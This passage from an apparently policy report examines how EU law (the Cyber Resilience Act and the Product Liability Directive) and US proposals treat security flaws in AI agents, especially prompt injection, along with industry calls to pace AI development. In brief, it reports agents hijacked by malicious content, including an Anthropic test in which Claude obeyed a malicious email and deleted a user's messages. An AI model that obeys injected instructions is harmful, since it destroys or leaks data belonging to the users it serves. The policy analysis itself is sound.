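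If waiting helps only a little, as may be the case with prompt injection, it pays only when both rules are in force. When a delay prevents only $3 million in total damage, a company that bears a quarter of that damage saves too little to justify waiting, even without a rival. A company that bears all of it saves the full $3 million but loses $10 million if its rival ships.

A smaller penalty would be enough to get companies to repair flaws. The company that put off a $1 million repair expected to lose $0.12 million while the flaw was secret, so an expected fine of more than $0.88 million would have changed its decision.

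The European Union has passed a law of each kind.

### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. It binds any company that supplies such a product in the EU as part of its business, wherever the company is based and even if the product is free. An agent that customers install, such as a code editor or a browser, clearly fits this definition.

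It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a hosted service. It does so only when the service is part of a product, the maker developed the service or is responsible for it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The Act's example is a phone app that needs a database the maker runs. The Act mostly does not cover services that customers reach only through a website. A separate EU law, Directive 2022/2555, covers cloud services from medium-sized and large companies.

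The table applies these definitions to some agents and components. Regulators could read the borderline cases differently.

| Product | How customers get it | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's editor | Installed on a computer | Covered |
| Claude for Chrome | Browser extension that depends on Anthropic's servers | Covered, together with the servers |
| Operator, at launch | Website | Outside the Act, as a cloud service |
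| A hosted agent that also has a phone app | App that depends on the maker's servers | Covered, together with the servers |
| MCP software development kits | Free components for other makers' products | Outside the main rules unless the original maker earns money from them |

The same hosted agent can therefore fall under the Act or outside it, depending on whether its maker also offers an app. A company could avoid the Act by offering a risky agent only on its website, though it would lose customers who want the agent on their own machines.

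The Act's rules on free components come close to Anthropic's position on MCP's stdio. Application makers must take care when they build in outside code. If they find a flaw in that code, they must tell whoever maintains it and fix the flaw in their own product. A foundation that supports free software for commercial use can count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and faces no fines. The Linux Foundation, which took over MCP, may be one.

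### What makers must report

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that disclosure rested mainly on voluntary practice until this year. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know to be "actively exploited". A flaw meets the Act's definition of this term if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

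The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and a fuller notification, including any steps users can take, within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

Makers must also report severe incidents, such as an attack that runs malicious code on a customer's system. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), stewards also have to report, to the extent that they help develop the product.

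The maker must then tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and how to protect themselves. The Act sets no fixed deadline for this, but if the maker is slow, the national team can tell users itself.

These duties began on time. The Irish NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guidance page updated on 11 September, confirms that reporting has started and that the full product rules follow in December 2027. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the consolidated version still carries the original publication date of 20 November 2024, which suggests a correction rather than a later amendment. In December 2025, the European Commission adopted rules on when a national team may delay passing a notification to its counterparts in other countries, but these rules give makers no extra time to report.

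### One flaw, with and without an attack

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that customers in the EU install on their computers, and opening a malicious project makes the agent run an attacker's program. In one case, a researcher reports the flaw to the company at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October 2026, and nobody has used it. In another, the company learns at the same time, from reliable evidence, that a criminal has used the flaw to steal a customer's access keys.

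| Date | Researcher's report, no attack | Known attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October, 9 a.m. | No duty to notify | The deadlines start |
| 6 October, 9 a.m. | – | Early warning due |
| 8 October, 9 a.m. | – | Fuller notification due |
| 15 October | – | Company releases a fix |
| 29 October | – | Final report due |
| Telling users | Not required | Required, with no fixed deadline |

In the first case, the company can leave the report unanswered without breaking the reporting rules. The researcher may notify the authorities voluntarily, but that doesn't start any of the company's deadlines.

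Most of the flaws that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 resemble the first case. The reporting duty would probably not have applied to EchoLeak, Copilot's settings flaw or Cursor's git.exe flaw if it had existed then, because there was no record of attacks. The duty also depends on what the maker knows, and a company that keeps few records of its agent's actions is less likely to find reliable evidence of an attack.

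In the second case, the final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. If the company has neither a fix nor a workaround for a prompt injection flaw, the 14 days never start, although the national team can ask for an intermediate report.

### The duties from December 2027

The rules that would help the researcher in the first case apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then have a coordinated disclosure policy and procedures for handling outside reports. They must handle flaws for a support period of at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. A maker of frequently updated software may fix only the latest version if customers can move to it for free.

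Each maker must also name a single point of contact where users can report flaws, and that contact can't consist only of automated tools. This rule might have prevented the lost invitation at Cursor and the unread reports at Cline.

Annex I to the Act requires makers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, once an update is out, to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the products it affected. They may withhold these details until users have had a chance to install the update. Such a duty would have required Cursor to announce the fix it made for Manifold but left out of its changelog. The annex sets no deadline for fixes, though, so a regulator would have to decide whether Cursor's seven months counted as delay.

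Companies may still argue about what counts as a vulnerability, but the Act defines the term broadly, as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. It doesn't exempt flaws that the maker has documented, can't fully repair or excludes from its bug bounty. The product must also be secure under conditions that the maker could reasonably foresee, which would easily include a programmer opening an unfamiliar project. That test would make it harder for Cursor to defend its first answer, that customers choose which projects to bring in. It is much less clear what a regulator could demand for injections that no known design fully prevents, beyond limits on what a hijacked agent can reach.

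The Act also lets a maker release unfinished software that doesn't comply, for a limited test period, if a visible sign says that it doesn't comply and is only for testing. Anthropic's first pilot of Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 volunteers, looks like the kind of release this exception is meant for. A "preview" that every paying customer can use for months would be harder to defend as a test.

### Liability for defective software

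The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date one day earlier than in the original wording. Each country applies the directive through its own laws, so some details may differ.

Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. According to the law firm Reed Smith, software and AI both count as products, and a failure to provide security updates can itself be a defect.

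The directive also extends how long a maker is responsible. heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that responsibility used to end when the product reached the user, but now lasts as long as the maker controls the product. Being able to send updates counts as control. A maker can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but IBF Solutions, a consultancy on product rules, notes that a maker still in control loses this defence if updates needed for safety are missing. Agent makers update their products constantly, so few could claim that they no longer control them.

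They can't exclude this liability by contract either, so a clause that makes the customer responsible for everything the agent reads wouldn't free them from it. A prominent warning might still affect what a court thinks users were entitled to expect.

This raises the maker's share of the damage in the release model, but only for some kinds of damage. European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the directive covers damage to natural persons, so an employer whose hiring notes leak through an assistant can't use it. The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, but a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough on its own for a claim. A private customer whose agent obeyed a malicious email and deleted their messages, as Claude did in one of Anthropic's tests, might have a claim. If the agent had instead copied the messages to a stranger, the customer probably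 wouldn't have a claim under this directive, and most of the attacks on agents steal data.

### US guidance is voluntary

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The center gave companies, academics and the public 60 days to send examples and recommendations. According to CIO Dive, NIST warned that unchecked risks could affect public safety and "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations".

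The request collects material that NIST might use for guidance. It isn't binding, and NIST doesn't regulate software companies. CISA's notes on individual flaws, such as those in Copilot and Cursor, help defenders decide what to patch but don't require the makers to fix anything.

The White House has shown little interest in more rules. In September David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said developers must make their own technology safe and called the fears about AI "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

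### What AI leaders asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter later had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its stated reason is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

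The signatories work at these companies, and their firsthand account of competition matches the reasoning in the release model. But it is about how fast AI research advances, and they don't claim that competition made anyone ignore a security report.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House, but it was voluntary.

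A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

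On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they start developing a model or want to use one internally.
- **Testing and auditing.** A federal agency or a licensed outside body would check the companies' work. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to see whether a thief could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
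- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- **Speed limits.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- **Pacing.** The government could block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and that OpenAI has taken a similar step. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies could exceed these limits only after showing adequate safeguards.

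### Sacks's objection

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Simple arithmetic supports his argument. If audits and assessments cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up with $20 million would pay 25 per cent. Amodei describes his outline as legislation for frontier AI, which suggests that small models would be exempt, but much depends on where Congress would set the threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

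His objection is weaker against rules on security reports. Monitoring an address for reports costs far less than an outside audit, and young companies such as Cursor were among the worst at handling them.

### Stronger models, not products already sold

The 2026 proposals are about developing stronger models, and none would require a company to answer a researcher, fix a reported flaw by a deadline or tell customers about it. The security tests in Amodei's outline would protect Anthropic's and its rivals' models from theft, but would not protect customers from a hijacked agent. The harm from a stolen access key or a leaked mailbox would fall far below the leaked bill's $1 billion threshold.

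Customers might see some indirect benefit. Risk assessments and outside testing could reveal that a new model is easy to hijack before a company builds an agent on it. Slower development might also free engineers to repair existing products, although the more than 100 engineers Anthropic plans to reassign will join its safety team. But a delay could also leave customers less secure, because they would use older models for longer, and Anthropic's newer models have resisted injections better than its older ones.

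US legislation on AI has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may not welcome it.
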